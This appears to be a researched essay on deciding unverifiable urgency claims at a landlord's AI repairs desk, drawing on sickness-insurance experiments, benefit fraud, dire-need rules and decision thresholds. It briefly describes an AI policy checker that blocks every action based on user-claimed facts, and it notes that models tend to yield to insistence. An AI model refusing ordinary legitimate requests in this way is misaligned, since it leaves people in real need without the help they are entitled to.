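A claim to be too ill for work resembles an urgency claim more closely than a coin toss does. The person reports how bad things are, others can only partly verify it, and the person gains by making the claim. In 1988, most Swedish workers could stay home sick for a week before they needed a doctor's certificate. Insurance replaced 90% of most people's wages, and union agreements often added more.

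In the second half of that year, insurance offices in the city of Gothenburg and the rural county of Jämtland set the deadline by date of birth. People born on an even date didn't need a certificate until the fifteenth day, while people born on an odd date needed one from the eighth. This relaxed the rule for half the members in Gothenburg and tightened it for half in Jämtland, where everyone had had the later deadline since January 1987. Since people don't choose their birthdays, any difference between the groups should come from the deadline. *Monitoring sickness insurance claimants* (Hesselius, Johansson and Larsson, 2005) compared the groups using records on about 300,000 people.

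Trusting people for an extra week before requiring a certificate lengthened the average absence from 11.86 to 12.64 days, or 6.6%. In Gothenburg, people with the later deadline were only a third as likely to return to work on day seven as people who were about to need a certificate. On day 14, just before their own deadline, they were more than three times as likely to return as the others. Deadlines were assigned by birth date, which doesn't determine when an illness ends, so many people were timing their return to the deadline.

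The number of absences did not change. People seem to have extended absences for real illnesses more than they invented new illnesses. But neither group needed a certificate for the first week, so the experiment could not show how many people would invent an illness if checks began on the first day. It is also unclear how much of the extra time off was dishonest. The insurance offices had hoped that longer rest would reduce relapses, and the unchanged number of absences counts against this. But some people under the stricter rule may have gone back to work ill to avoid seeing a doctor, in which case the certificate requirement suppressed true claims.

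Swedish insurance offices very rarely rejected a doctor's certificate. Requiring one shortened absences because people had to go and get it, not because doctors caught anyone. These figures show that an operator can't measure a check's effect by counting the claims it rejects.

The published version of the study, *Effects of eligibility screening in the sickness insurance* (Hartman, Hesselius and Johansson, 2013), covered 270,000 people and found an average increase of 0.6 days. The increase varied widely among workers, which neither average shows. Yakymovych (2024), in *Medical certificates and sickness absence*, reanalysed the experiment with a machine-learning method that sorted workers by 56 characteristics. Absences grew by 0.42 days in the quarter of workers who responded least to the later deadline and by 2.04 days in the quarter who responded most. The chance that an absence ended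 in its second week rose by three percentage points in the first group and by 25 in the second.

The workers who responded most tended to be men, to have low incomes and little education, and to have taken a lot of sick leave before. Yakymovych calculated that requiring certificates from everybody after a week cost society more than it saved, but that requiring them only from the more responsive workers would be worthwhile. A landlord should be careful with this idea, because someone with a long record of sick leave may be exploiting the system or may often be sick, just as a tenant who has reported five heating failures may have a bad boiler.

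People also respond to what others around them do. Hesselius, Johansson and Vikström (2013), in *Monitoring and norms in sickness insurance*, found that workers who did not get the later deadline also took more sick leave during the experiment. If they were following their colleagues, the comparison between birth dates understates the effect of trusting everybody, because sick leave rose in the comparison group too. The laboratory evidence points the other way. When Abeler and colleagues led some participants to expect more high reports from others, those participants lied no more than the rest. The Swedish result deserves more weight for a queue that people use for years, because seeing colleagues stay at home for an extra week is more persuasive than reading a few paragraphs in a laboratory.

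The Swedish numbers will not hold everywhere. Yakymovych notes that researchers found no increase in absence when a Norwegian municipality relaxed its certificate rule for public employees.

### Unemployment aid on the claimant's word

Pandemic Unemployment Assistance is the largest recent example of a government taking people at their word. GAO's *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance*, a report on how states tried to control fraud in the programme, describes the procedure in its first nine months. An applicant certified that she had lost work for one of the reasons listed in the law, and the state approved the claim and sent the money. The average benefit was $232 a week, and for part of the period the federal government added another $600. States could also pay for weeks before the application. Many applicants were self-employed, so states had no employer to ask.

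GAO found a higher rate of fraud in this programme than in the other unemployment schemes. In one case, an applicant certified that COVID-19 had forced him to stop his lawn-care business in early February 2020, when his state had no reported cases and no restrictions. The state paid him for 28 weeks without checking. Other, larger cases had little to do with anyone's circumstances. One person used stolen identities to file about 250 claims across several states, and GAO found an email address associated with more than 2,000 other payments.

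Claims fell abruptly once states began to check who was applying. Arizona, a state of roughly seven million people, received 570,400 new claims in the week that ended on 10 October 2020, according to Axios' *How Arizona's unemployment office saw a decline in PUA claims* (2021). It then hired the company ID.me to verify the identity of new applicants, and a month later the weekly figure was 6,700. Axios' *States' weekly Pandemic Unemployment Assistance initial claims* (2021) reports that Florida's claims dropped by 90.6% in the week it introduced fraud controls.

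Arizona's claims had already fallen this way once, after the state tightened vetting that summer and stopped letting new applicants claim for several past weeks at once. The Washington Examiner's *Unemployment claims plummet after Arizona retools process to deter fraud* reported in August that weekly claims had dropped from 266,674 to 52,293. By October they were eleven times higher than that. People who file false claims for a living look for new gaps in the vetting, so an operator can't measure the base rate once and rely on it indefinitely.

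A claim that disappears when a check is introduced may have come from an honest person who couldn't pass it, so we can't conclude that 99% of Arizona's claims were false. Arizona Department of Economic Security's *DES Expands ID.me Identity Verification* (2020), a press release, comes close to that conclusion when it refers to "millions of fraudulent claims", but a count of claims isn't a count of people, since one criminal can file hundreds. Colorado sent 2.1 million claims to ID.me and 12.7% came back verified. The other 87.3% include stolen identities, people who gave up, people without the right documents and people who had found work. CPR News' *Unemployment payouts have dropped 40 percent* (2021) found that enrolment in the state had fallen from about 220,000 to 160,000 since the checks began. Enrolment would drop like this if the checks were stopping thieves, but also if they were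 shutting out people who needed the money.

*Unemployment Insurance Fraud in the Debit Card Market* (Khetan, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2024) separates the two explanations better than the claim counts do. The study used 35 million transactions on the debit cards that states use to pay benefits. It sorted the cards by how suspicious their activity looked, and used the different times at which states introduced identity checks to estimate the checks' effect. The checks cut payouts to suspicious cards by 27% and left the others largely unaffected, which is good evidence that most honest recipients got through. The result also suggests that the checks removed much less of the stolen money than a 99% fall in claims implies. However, card data can't show people who gave up before they received a card.

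In December 2020, Congress began requiring applicants to document their past work, but this helped less than it might have. A federal oversight committee found in April 2024 that states had few ways to verify what self-employed people said they had earned, according to GAO. Some states also applied new identity checks only to new claims. One suspicious claim, filed in July 2020, a month before its state introduced the check, ran for 65 weeks and cost more than $13,000.

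Much of this disaster could not happen at a repairs desk, because the landlord already knows who its tenants are and where they live, and a criminal abroad gains nothing by sending a heating engineer to a stranger's flat. A repairs desk still faces the smaller problem seen with the lawn-care business, where a real person says something convenient about his own circumstances. None of the headline figures isolates that group, so 11% to 15% is a poor estimate of the share of urgency claims that are false, and 99% is a much worse one.

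SNAP, the US food-aid programme, checks identity and circumstances separately. Federal rules require it to give households with almost no money or savings their first benefits within seven days. The office must confirm who the applicant is, but it can postpone proof of income and most other facts if waiting for it would delay the benefits. If the proof doesn't arrive later, the benefits stop. The identity check stops an applicant with 250 names at the start, and the agency risks only a month or two of food benefits on everyone else.

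### A fast lane at Disney

Disney's American theme parks offer a closer comparison to the repairs desk than any benefit does. Until October 2013, visitors who told staff that a disability made it hard to stand in line could get a Guest Assistance Card. Staff asked for no medical proof, and the card often let the visitor's whole party use a much shorter line. Disney then replaced it with a system that gave card holders a return time, roughly as far off as the wait in the ordinary line, and families of autistic visitors sued.

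In one of these cases, *A.L. v. Walt Disney Parks and Resorts*, Disney defended the change with a study of a popular ride, where the small percentage of visitors who held the card took up a far larger share of the capacity. A federal judge in Florida ruled for Disney in 2020 and found that going back to something like unlimited quick access would fundamentally alter its business.

The study shows how much of a ride's capacity a fast lane can take up, but it gives little evidence of how many card holders were lying. A child who really can't stand in line will also ride again with her brothers if the second wait is five minutes instead of an hour. A landlord can misread its own figures in the same way. If priority jobs suddenly take up half the engineers' week, the cause may be false claims, or a few genuine claimants who now report every fault through the priority channel because it works.

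### When asking gets harder

The simplest response to false claims is to make claiming harder by requiring a longer form, a phone call or an office visit. This reduces f, but it can also reduce h.

Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied what happened when the US Social Security Administration closed local field offices, where staff help people apply for disability benefits. The closings did not change who was entitled to benefits, but in the surrounding areas applications fell by 10% and the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16%. The losses were largest among people with moderately severe conditions and people with little education. Longer waits at the remaining offices seem to have mattered more than the extra travel.

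The gap between those two percentages suggests that hassle does not mainly drive away people who don't qualify. Suppose that 100 people used to apply and 50 of them qualified. After the closing, 90 apply and 42 qualify. If the agency judged the remaining applications as before, eight of the ten people who dropped out would have qualified, compared with half of the original applicants. Some of the difference may arise because people who still applied had less help and filed weaker applications, in which case the closing hurt them too.

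A queue can have a better base rate and still serve people worse. The next table uses invented numbers for 100 tenants, ten of whom have urgent cases.

| How a tenant claims urgency | True claims | False claims | Base rate | Urgent homes that never claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence in a message | 10 | 9 | 53% | 0 |
| A form and a supporting letter | 7 | 3 | 70% | 3 |

Three cold homes are now in the ordinary line, and leaving each one there does more harm than letting a false claim to the front. A manager who sees only the claims will miss this and think the form has worked. People who don't manage to complete the form will often have poor English, little schooling or a newborn to look after.

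Checking a claim is different from making it a hassle to submit. Reading a thermostat takes a tenant ten seconds and bears directly on whether her case is urgent, while finding the right office takes a morning and shows only that she had the time.

### When the checker is wrong

Governments have also used software to decide which claims are fraudulent. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to look for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported. The system sent questions to the people it flagged, often through an online account they no longer used, and treated a missing reply as grounds for a finding of fraud. People found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefit and pay a penalty of up to four times that amount. The agency later reviewed 22,427 cases in which the system had found fraud without human involvement, and concluded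 that 93% of them were not fraud.

An employer and a worker can disagree about a date or a week's wages for many innocent reasons, so a mismatch is weak evidence of a lie, and a failure to reply is even weaker. An agent at the repairs desk would repeat Michigan's error if it asked the newborn's mother for a photograph of the boiler and marked her claim as false after two hours without a reply, when she may have been feeding the baby.

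Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake on a larger scale. It spread people's annual income evenly over the year and demanded money back from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients whose earnings had varied. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has used a model more cautiously, to select requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for staff to review, with a person making the final decision. But the department's assessment in February 2024, which campaigners obtained through a freedom of information request, found that the model's selections differed significantly by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Someone who needs an advance and is selected has to wait while an official reviews her case, even though selection isn't an accusation.

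All three systems looked for fraud in payments already made or about to be made. A false accusation in a repairs queue does less harm than a demand for thousands of dollars, but the harm comes sooner. A tenant who is refused an emergency visit is left cold that night, whereas she could appeal against a debt before paying it.

### Measuring the rate at the repairs desk

The laboratory and Swedish figures give a landlord a rough starting point. In the Swedish experiment, a week without checks extended 3% of absences into the second week among the least responsive workers and 25% among the most responsive. The coin tosses imply that 23% of people with something to gain will lie. Suppose one tenant in ten has an urgent case and says so. As f, the share of other tenants who falsely claim urgency, rises from 3% to 25%, the base rate, the share of urgent claims that are true, falls from 79% to 31%.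 That range is too wide to guide decisions at the desk, so the landlord has to measure its own rate.

The landlord can record whether claims were true with little extra work, because an engineer eventually visits every home. She can see whether the boiler works, read the room temperature and notice whether there is a cot. The landlord should choose the claims for this record at random, since a sample of suspicious-looking claims would make tenants appear less honest than they are. If 69% of all claims are true, an estimate from 200 claims will usually be within six or seven percentage points of that figure, while an estimate from 50 can be 13 points out.

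The engineer should record whether the claim was true, mistaken, exaggerated or invented, and use a separate code when she can't tell. Payments that nobody could assess made up almost half of the pandemic aid that the Labor Department called improper, and readers of its figures took them for fraud. Some claims will always need the separate code, because a boiler that failed on Monday may be running again on Tuesday.

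The landlord cannot estimate h from a record of claims, but can do so by phoning a few randomly chosen tenants in the routine category and asking whether their homes show any of the emergency signs. If several do, the desk has a problem that checking claims will not fix.

The landlord should start these measurements before publishing the new priority categories and continue them afterwards, because the rate that matters is the one after tenants learn how a claim affects their place in the queue. If the share of homes reported as below 16°C doubles in a mild November, that would suggest f has changed.

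### What AI changes

Writing a convincing claim used to take time, which limited how many people made one. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for public services where AI has removed that limit. They define agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents and strains the service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents.

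The search covered 12 countries. Language models helped by naming 2,288 candidate services, and a human reviewer checked the cases. To be included, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make applying easier, evidence that demand had changed, and a statement from the government or a reputable outside source that AI was responsible. That left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. In 58 of them, officials themselves blamed AI.

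An official who blames AI for a backlog may be wrong, and in some of the services requests began rising before ChatGPT existed. Schmitz and colleagues therefore make no claim about how much of any surge AI caused. They also think they have missed cases, because staff who can spot a letter that reads like a chatbot's can't tell when AI has filled in a form with five short boxes.

In the 84 cases, requests grew in complexity more often than in number. Of these cases, 76 were classed as surges in complexity and 50 as surges in volume, with 42 in both groups. Some German social courts blamed AI-written claims for most of a 55% rise in cases in 2025, and some of the letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. There is no evidence that these claimants had become more likely to win.

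Most of the people involved seem to have acted in good faith. Making claims easier to write can raise h as well as f, because a chatbot that helps one tenant exaggerate a dripping tap will also help another explain, in a language she barely writes, that water is running into the fuse box. Before chatbots, when Boston introduced an app for requesting municipal services, reports rose by 33%, according to research that Schmitz and colleagues cite. An increase like that could consist of potholes that people had never bothered to report.

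So a surge in claims does not by itself show that tenants have become less honest, but it does mean that the agent should stop treating a detailed, fluent and moving message as a sign of truth. Detail once took some effort to write and gave a liar more chances to slip up. Now a chatbot can supply details such as a baby's cough or frost on the inside of the window to anyone who asks. Short questions with factual answers, such as the temperature in the room, leave less space for invented detail, though a tenant can still type a false number.

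Governments had responded in a little over half of the cases. They introduced AI tools of their own in 21 cases and added friction, meaning fees, limits or extra steps, in 14. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, and Japanese authorities used internet addresses to block some submissions to a public consultation. Schmitz and colleagues think it plausible that governments will come to rely on friction by default, because it is quick to introduce during a surge. They warn that it falls hardest on poorer people and those who struggle with technology. The closed field offices in the US had the same effect.

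AI has also made evidence easier to forge. In Brazil, people have tried to obtain temporary disability benefit with medical certificates made by AI, and the government has responded with AI tools meant to detect them. The 84 cases don't show how common such forgeries are, and the Brazilian one doesn't give a rate for other countries. But certificates are the kind of check that shortened absences in Sweden, where people had to see a doctor to get one. If a worker can produce a certificate in a minute at home, the requirement will mainly burden honest people, who will still go to the clinic.

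Forged documents got past officials before AI. In its review of pandemic claims, GAO found that a state had accepted a tax form with several different fonts and a Social Security number that wasn't the applicant's. An image generator would now get the fonts right, but the number still wouldn't match the one in a government database, which the forger can't edit. A photograph of a thermostat is therefore weak evidence for the repairs desk, however real it looks. A reading from a smart meter or a boiler that reports its own faults is much stronger, provided it goes directly to the landlord.

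## Deciding a claim that cannot be checked

Suppose the landlord has found that 69% of urgency claims are true, which is its base rate. On a Thursday evening, the agent receives a message from a tenant who says the boiler is dead, the thermostat reads 14°C and the baby is three weeks old. The agent can send an engineer in the morning or leave the job in the normal queue.

Either choice may be wrong. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, F the cost of a false grant and M the cost of a wrongful refusal. If the agent grants the claim, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p)F. If it refuses, the expected loss is pM. Granting is better when

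pM > (1 − p)F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose for the newborn's home a wrongful refusal is 20 times as bad as a false grant. With M = 20 and F = 1, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%, so the agent should send the engineer even if it thinks the claim is probably false. For two healthy adults without hot water, M might be only 3, which raises the threshold to 1/4, or 25%.

The formula comes from medicine. In 1975, Pauker and Kassirer worked out how likely a disease must be before a doctor who can't run any more tests should treat it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives this threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. This is the same formula, with B in place of M and H in place of F.

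Djulbegovic and colleagues note that doctors have not used the model widely because its thresholds look implausible compared with the ones they use in practice. A housing manager may feel the same about 5%, which means accepting up to 20 false claims for every true one. But the landlord can decide the claim about the newborn's home without knowing exactly how bad each kind of mistake would be. If false grants are twice as bad as the landlord thought, the threshold rises from 5% to 9%, still well below 31%, the lowest base rate that seemed plausible for the desk. A much smaller error could change the decision on the hot-water claim, so the landlord should focus on estimating the harm of mistakes in claims like that one.

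### What belongs in the two costs

When jobs are equally long, a false grant adds no waiting in total, so F would be close to zero if the landlord counted the false claimant's gain like any other. The landlord has good reason not to count it, since the household got it by saying something untrue while eight others kept to the rule. (Honest mistakes are a harder case, and a landlord who counts the gain from those will set F lower.)

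Suppose a day's wait does w times as much harm in the newborn's home as in an ordinary one. The 5.6 days that priority saves the family come out of the other eight households' time, so F is 5.6. M is the 5.6w of harm the family would suffer, minus the 5.6 that a refusal would spare the others. The threshold is

F / (F + M) = 5.6 / 5.6w = 1/w

If a landlord decided, when writing the posted rule, that a day in such a home does ten times the usual harm, the landlord has already chosen a threshold of 10%. Thresholds of 5% and 25% correspond to 21 times and 4 times the usual harm.

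F can also be higher because one of the eight households may have an urgent problem it hasn't reported. It can rise further if the agent calls out a contractor instead of reordering the line, since the landlord then has to pay the fee as well.

An agent can easily count the same uncertainty twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn about this for diseases that doctors define by the very outcome they are trying to prevent, because the chance of that outcome then enters both the probability and the estimate of harm. Urgency has the same problem, since to claim urgency is to claim that waiting would cause serious harm. M is an average, so it should already allow for the fact that most babies would get through a cold week unharmed. Suppose the agent thinks it 40% likely that the tenant has described the boiler, the temperature and the baby correctly. If it then multiplies this by a one-in-ten chance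 that such a baby would fall ill, it gets 4% and refuses a claim it should have granted. To avoid this, p should cover only whether the facts listed in the posted rule are true, and M should cover whatever might follow from them.

### When a check is worth making

The agent can also ask for evidence before it decides. Take a check that always gives the right answer. It prevents both errors, but it takes effort, which costs c, and it makes true claimants wait, which does each of them harm d. The check is worth making when

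c + pd < the smaller of pM and (1 − p)F

The right-hand side is the expected loss from the better of the two unchecked choices. For the newborn's home, with p at 69%, the better choice is to grant, with an expected loss of 0.31. If a delay of 5.6 days does 20 units of harm, a delay of one day does about 3.6. Waiting a day for a birth certificate therefore does an expected 0.69 × 3.6, or about 2.5, units of harm before anyone reads it, which is about eight times the loss that checking could prevent.

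Suppose p is 30% for the hot-water claim. Without a check, granting it is still the better choice, with an expected loss of 0.7. A day's delay now has an expected loss of only 0.3 × 3/5.6, or 0.16, so a one-day check is worth making if it adds less than 0.54 in other losses.

Real checks also make mistakes. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains how an imperfect test splits the single threshold into two. Below the lower one, the doctor neither tests nor treats, and above the upper one she treats without testing. Suppose that 90% of tenants with a true claim could get a supporting letter in time, and that 20% of tenants with a false claim could produce a convincing one too. Even if the letter costs nothing and arrives at once, asking for it is better than refusing outright only if

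p × 0.9 × M > (1 − p) × 0.2 × F

and better than granting outright only if

(1 − p) × 0.8 × F > p × 0.1 × M

The table gives the resulting ranges for p.

| Claim | Refuse without asking | Ask for the letter | Grant without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn, no heating (M = 20) | below 1% | 1% to 29% | above 29% |
| Healthy adults, no hot water (M = 3) | below 7% | 7% to 73% | above 73% |

At a base rate of 69%, asking the newborn's mother for a letter does more harm than good, even if the request adds no other burden, because one honest family in ten will fail to produce it. For the adults without hot water, asking for the same letter does only slightly more good than harm, so the agent should grant the claim without it if the request adds a burden of more than 0.04 units.

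*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* points out that a test is useful only if its result could change what the doctor does next. If the agent would send the engineer whether or not a photograph of the boiler arrives, it should not ask for the photograph.

### What should change the estimate

The agent should start from the base rate for that kind of claim and adjust it for what it knows about this one. Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment. The agent converts the probability to odds, so that 31% becomes 0.31/0.69, or 0.45, and multiplies the odds by

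share of true claims that have this feature / share of false claims that have it

The shares in these examples are invented. Suppose 40% of true heating claims come from homes where the boiler also broke down last winter, but only 10% of false claims do. If the landlord's records show such a breakdown, the odds that the claim is true go up fourfold, and the probability rises from 31% to 64%. Suppose instead that the only evidence is that the tenant sounds distressed, as do 60% of people making true claims and 50% of people making false ones. The probability then rises only from 31% to 35%.

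The agent should give weight to specific details when it can check them against something the tenant doesn't control. If she quotes a fault code, the agent can look up whether her boiler model uses that code. A match is only moderate evidence, because someone who was lying could find a valid code in the manual. If the code belongs to a different make, the agent should ask her about it.

Evidence that is hard to fake should move the estimate most, in either direction. Suppose the boiler sends its own log to the landlord, and the log shows it heating the flat normally within the past hour. If such a log appears in 1% of true claims and 50% of false ones, the probability falls from 31% to below 1%, too low even for the newborn's home. Many boilers send no log, and a tenant who moved in last month has no repair history, so the agent should not change its estimate because such records are missing.

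The agent should give little weight to distress or insistence, just as it should give little weight to fluency now that chatbots can write people's messages. Someone in real trouble may type four curt words. A tenant's fourth message within an hour shows that they badly want a visit, which was already clear. If that message reports that the room has dropped from 14°C to 11°C, the agent should consider the new reading and ignore the repetition. The landlord should include this rule in the agent's instructions, because language models tend to comply with people who keep insisting.

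### One message from many senders

If two tenants send the same message and the landlord's records on them look alike, the agent has no basis for treating them differently, so its decision about one is in effect a decision about everyone who might send that message. Anthropic's Claude models usually can't verify who is writing to them, so the constitution Anthropic published for them in January 2026 recommends imagining everyone who might plausibly send a message and choosing the response that would be best across all of them.

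In the formula, p is the share of senders whose claim is true. If 100 tenants send the message about the newborn and 69 are telling the truth, granting every claim leads to a loss of 31 units, and refusing every claim leads to a loss of 69 × 20, or 1,380. If only five were telling the truth, the loss would be 95 from granting and 100 from refusing.

By choosing the threshold, the landlord accepted that the agent would grant some false claims. The agent can therefore grant a request without concluding that this particular tenant is honest, and it doesn't need to question her until it feels sure. If her claim later turns out to be false, that doesn't prove the agent decided badly.

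A policy also affects how many people get priority, and that number changes the harms in the formula. Take the earlier model of the desk, in which one home in ten is urgent and a day's wait there does ten times the usual harm. If only the urgent home has priority and the agent wrongly gives it to a second home, the other households suffer about 7 units of harm. If nine homes in ten, including the urgent one, already have priority and the agent wrongly adds the tenth, the others suffer about 54 units, half of it in the urgent home, which no longer goes ahead of anyone. The threshold for granting one more claim rises from 11% to 18%. The share of claims that are true has also fallen, from one in two to one in ten, so the agent should no longer grant a claim on the tenant's word alone. A threshold that the landlord worked out when few people were claiming urgency can therefore be too low once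 most of them are.

### The dire-need rule

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) applies its dire-need rule at the hearing offices that decide appeals over disability benefits. These offices generally take cases in order of arrival but speed up those they class as critical, including cases of dire need. A claimant is in dire need if she lacks the money to deal with an immediate threat to her health or safety. For example, she may have no food or medicine, or no heat, drinking water or electricity at home and no way to restore them. Financial hardship caused by missing benefit payments also counts.

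The claimant or someone else can allege dire need, and staff can raise it themselves if the file shows it. An employee who takes a call about dire need collects and writes up as much information as possible, and may ask for a written statement. Staff accept the allegation unless there is evidence against it, as they do at the first stage of a claim, and "err on the side of designating the case dire need".

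The office's chief judge, not the employee who hears the allegation, decides whether the case qualifies and briefly records why it does. The chief can delegate this to a manager or another judge. The office then immediately reviews whether the file alone supports a decision. If it doesn't, the claimant gets the first open hearing slot, though she keeps her right to 75 days' notice unless she waives it in writing.

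Like priority for terminal illness, priority for dire need does not decide whether the claimant is disabled. SSA sets a stricter test for priority for veterans with a total and permanent disability rating. It flags these cases only after the Department of Veterans Affairs has confirmed the rating through a data match or a letter. SSA can require this proof because the department has a record of the rating, whereas nobody keeps a register of people who have run out of food.

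The chief judge or the delegate must record the reason for removing a designation. State offices make the first decision on a claim, and the Social Security Administration has their examiners keep a dire-need flag throughout the process unless evidence in the file shows that it is wrong.

Designers of AI agents sometimes start from the opposite default. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a second model that checks a customer-service agent's actions before the agent takes them. The strict version, used as a baseline, accepts only what the agent has looked up in company records, "not user-claimed values", and blocks the action if any requirement remains unconfirmed. This amounts to setting p at zero for anything the records don't show. That may suit a shop deciding on refunds, where a wrongful refusal costs a customer some money for a while. At a repairs desk, it would turn away almost every family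 with a cold baby, because the landlord's records don't include the temperature of their living room.

### How the rule worked in practice

In August 2024, SSA made the rule more generous by giving homelessness its own category, adding the loss of heat, water or electricity to the examples of dire need, and letting staff designate a case from the file without an allegation (*Transmittal No. I-2-256*). That October, SSA (2024) told claimants' representatives that an allegation of homelessness or dire need would be enough.

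Some offices had been stricter than the written rule. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2022) found that SSA's policy already required staff to accept allegations of dire need without documents. But staff at three of the five offices GAO visited or interviewed said claimants had to supply documents, such as an eviction notice.

One office began asking everyone for documents partly because of abuse. Its managers told GAO that a local law firm had requested dire-need treatment for all of its cases, and the office could no longer tell which requests were real. By Bayes' rule, a claim that a lawyer makes in every case does not change the odds that it is true, because the lawyer makes it as often when it is false as when it is true. The requests therefore could not help the office identify which of the firm's clients were in dire need. Without other evidence, the office could rely only on the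 rate of dire need among appellants in general. SSA flagged 2.5% of appeals for dire need between fiscal years 2010 and 2020, but the true rate may be a good deal higher, since representatives told GAO that most people without a lawyer may not know they can ask.

The office's response penalized honest claimants for the firm's conduct. Someone sleeping on a friend's sofa may have no eviction notice to send. The office could instead have kept accepting other people's word and asked each of the firm's clients what they lacked and since when. A landlord might face the same problem if a tenants' advice service, or an app that writes complaints, marked every repair as an emergency.

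Priority did make a difference. Critical cases of all kinds took a median of 266 days, compared with 469 for the rest, though GAO could not adjust for differences in complexity. GAO also did not examine whether the flagged cases deserved their flags, so nobody can tell from its figures how many allegations were true.

GAO did find signs of wrongful refusals. SSA's systems listed 94,189 appeals with a "homeless" label, but only 28.5% also had a flag that sped up the hearing. Some of the other claimants had probably found housing since, and SSA officials mentioned that some claimants had a stable long-term place in a shelter. But the officials also said that most cases with the label should have qualified as dire need. Many of these claimants had presumably told the agency about their situation, but the information never reached the part of the system that decided the order of hearings. Before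 the repairs agent asks a tenant for evidence, it should check what she has already told the landlord.

Audits by SSA's inspector general don't supply the missing base rate either. One of them, *The Social Security Administration's Processing of Priority Cases* (2024), examined first applications and found that staff or systems had missed four of 103 cases that might have qualified for priority. The auditors had picked those cases using diagnosis codes and a military list, which would not identify somebody without food. In a separate sample of 180 priority cases, 11 had avoidable delays. SSA had no overall time limit for priority cases, and the auditors recommended adding one.

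### Granting speed and not money

SSA also makes emergency payments to people already entitled to benefits, for reasons that include dire need. One employee enters the payment, another approves it, and a processing centre reviews it afterwards. SSA OIG's *Accuracy of Critical Payments* (2026) estimated that staff nevertheless mishandled 38% of almost 71,000 such payments in fiscal year 2023.

Staff made these mistakes, and they aren't evidence of whether the beneficiaries' claims were true. In one case, an employee paid a beneficiary $2,972 for two missed months but forgot to deduct $238 in Medicare premiums. Of the 20 errors in the auditors' sample that led to improper payments, 17 occurred when the processing centre adjusted people's records during its review. Staff making an urgent payment have to handle deductions, tax forms and old debts correctly in a hurry. Giving someone a place in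 a queue involves none of these, so a manager can usually reverse it by changing one entry.

If the newborn's mother also asks for a rent refund and a new boiler, the repairs agent should book the engineer on her word but send the other two requests through the usual process.

### Provisional and partial grants

A dire-need designation is a provisional grant, meaning that the claimant gets priority at once but can lose it if later evidence contradicts her claim. At the repairs desk, the agent would book the morning visit as soon as it read the message and go on gathering evidence overnight. True claimants then no longer have to wait for the check, so the harm d disappears from the calculation. Let v be the share of false grants that the check exposes while there is still time to give the slot to someone else. If the check never wrongly removes a true claim, it is worth making when

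c < v(1 − p)F

For the newborn's home, with p at 69% and v at one half, the right-hand side is about 0.16. That justifies checking the boiler's log or texting to ask for a second temperature reading, but not much more.

The landlord has to decide in advance what evidence will count as contradicting a tenant's claim. A log that shows the boiler working normally is a reason to cancel the visit, but an unanswered text at two in the morning is not. Cancelling recovers the slot only if it happens before the engineer arrives. It can also do more harm than refusing at the start, because a family that expects an engineer at eight may have turned down a relative's offer of a bed. Like SSA, the landlord should let only a named person remove priority, and that person should record the reason. The agent should tell the tenant at once so that she can respond.

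A partial grant gives the claimant the cheapest part of the help first. Suppose the agent has strong reasons for doubt and puts the newborn claim at only 15%. Lending the family a heater costs 0.2 units whether or not the claim is true, and if it is true, the heater reduces the harm of waiting for the engineer from 20 units to 3. The expected losses are

refuse: 0.15 × 20 = 3.0

send the engineer first: 0.85 × 1 = 0.85

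lend a heater and keep the job in its place: 0.2 + 0.15 × 3 = 0.65

Lending the heater is the best choice because it protects the baby without delaying anyone else. It also raises the threshold from 5% to 25% for moving the engineer's visit, since M for the visit is now 3. If the agent had put the claim's probability at 69%, lending only the heater would have an expected loss of about 2.3, compared with 0.31 for sending the engineer, so the family should get the visit as well.

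### Grants that cannot be undone

OpenAI's published guide to how its models should behave, the *Model Spec* (2025), calls for extra care with actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. In a queue, the effects of doing nothing can also be irreversible. If the agent holds the newborn's claim until it is certain, the family will already have spent a night at 14°C.

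The decision is harder when one person's gain is another's permanent loss. Suppose the landlord has one spare heater left this evening and two households want it. An engineer has just visited one, the home of an 81-year-old man, and found it at 13°C with a dead boiler. The heater would prevent 15 units of harm there. It would prevent 20 in the newborn's home if the claim is true, which the agent thinks is 69% likely. The expected benefit to the newborn's family is therefore 0.69 × 20 = 13.8 units, so without further evidence the heater should go to the man.

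A check is worth much more here than it was in the queue. If the agent could find out for certain about the newborn's home, it would send the heater there 69% of the time and prevent 20 units of harm instead of 15. The average gain is 0.69 × 5, or about 3.5 units. When the agent was only deciding the order of visits, a perfect check could save at most 0.31 units. The agent should therefore keep the heater at the depot for ten minutes while it phones the family and looks up the boiler's log, and send it to the man if it learns nothing new.

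## How often to check, and how to limit claims without checking

Tenants learn what a claim gets them, so the share of true claims depends partly on how the agent responds. The agent's threshold for granting a claim didn't account for this. Economists who study mechanism design, or how to write rules for people who pursue their own interests, have worked out how much checking it takes to keep claims honest.

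### Why free claims stop sorting people

Suppose every tenant wants the earliest visit, a tenant loses nothing by making a claim, and the agent can't check any claims. If one message gets an earlier visit than any other, every tenant does best by sending it, however warm her home is. Once they all send it, the agent can't tell them apart and might as well pick the order at random.

Asking for a finer urgency rating doesn't help. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, explain how honest reporting breaks down under a rule that serves the highest claim. Someone with a trivial problem has almost no chance of being served if she reports it honestly, so she reports the maximum. People with moderate problems then have to do the same, and finally so do people with serious ones. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical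 Control using Karma Economies* (2025) makes a similar prediction about fast lanes. If priority follows stated urgency, drivers who leave home on time get no benefit unless they exaggerate too.

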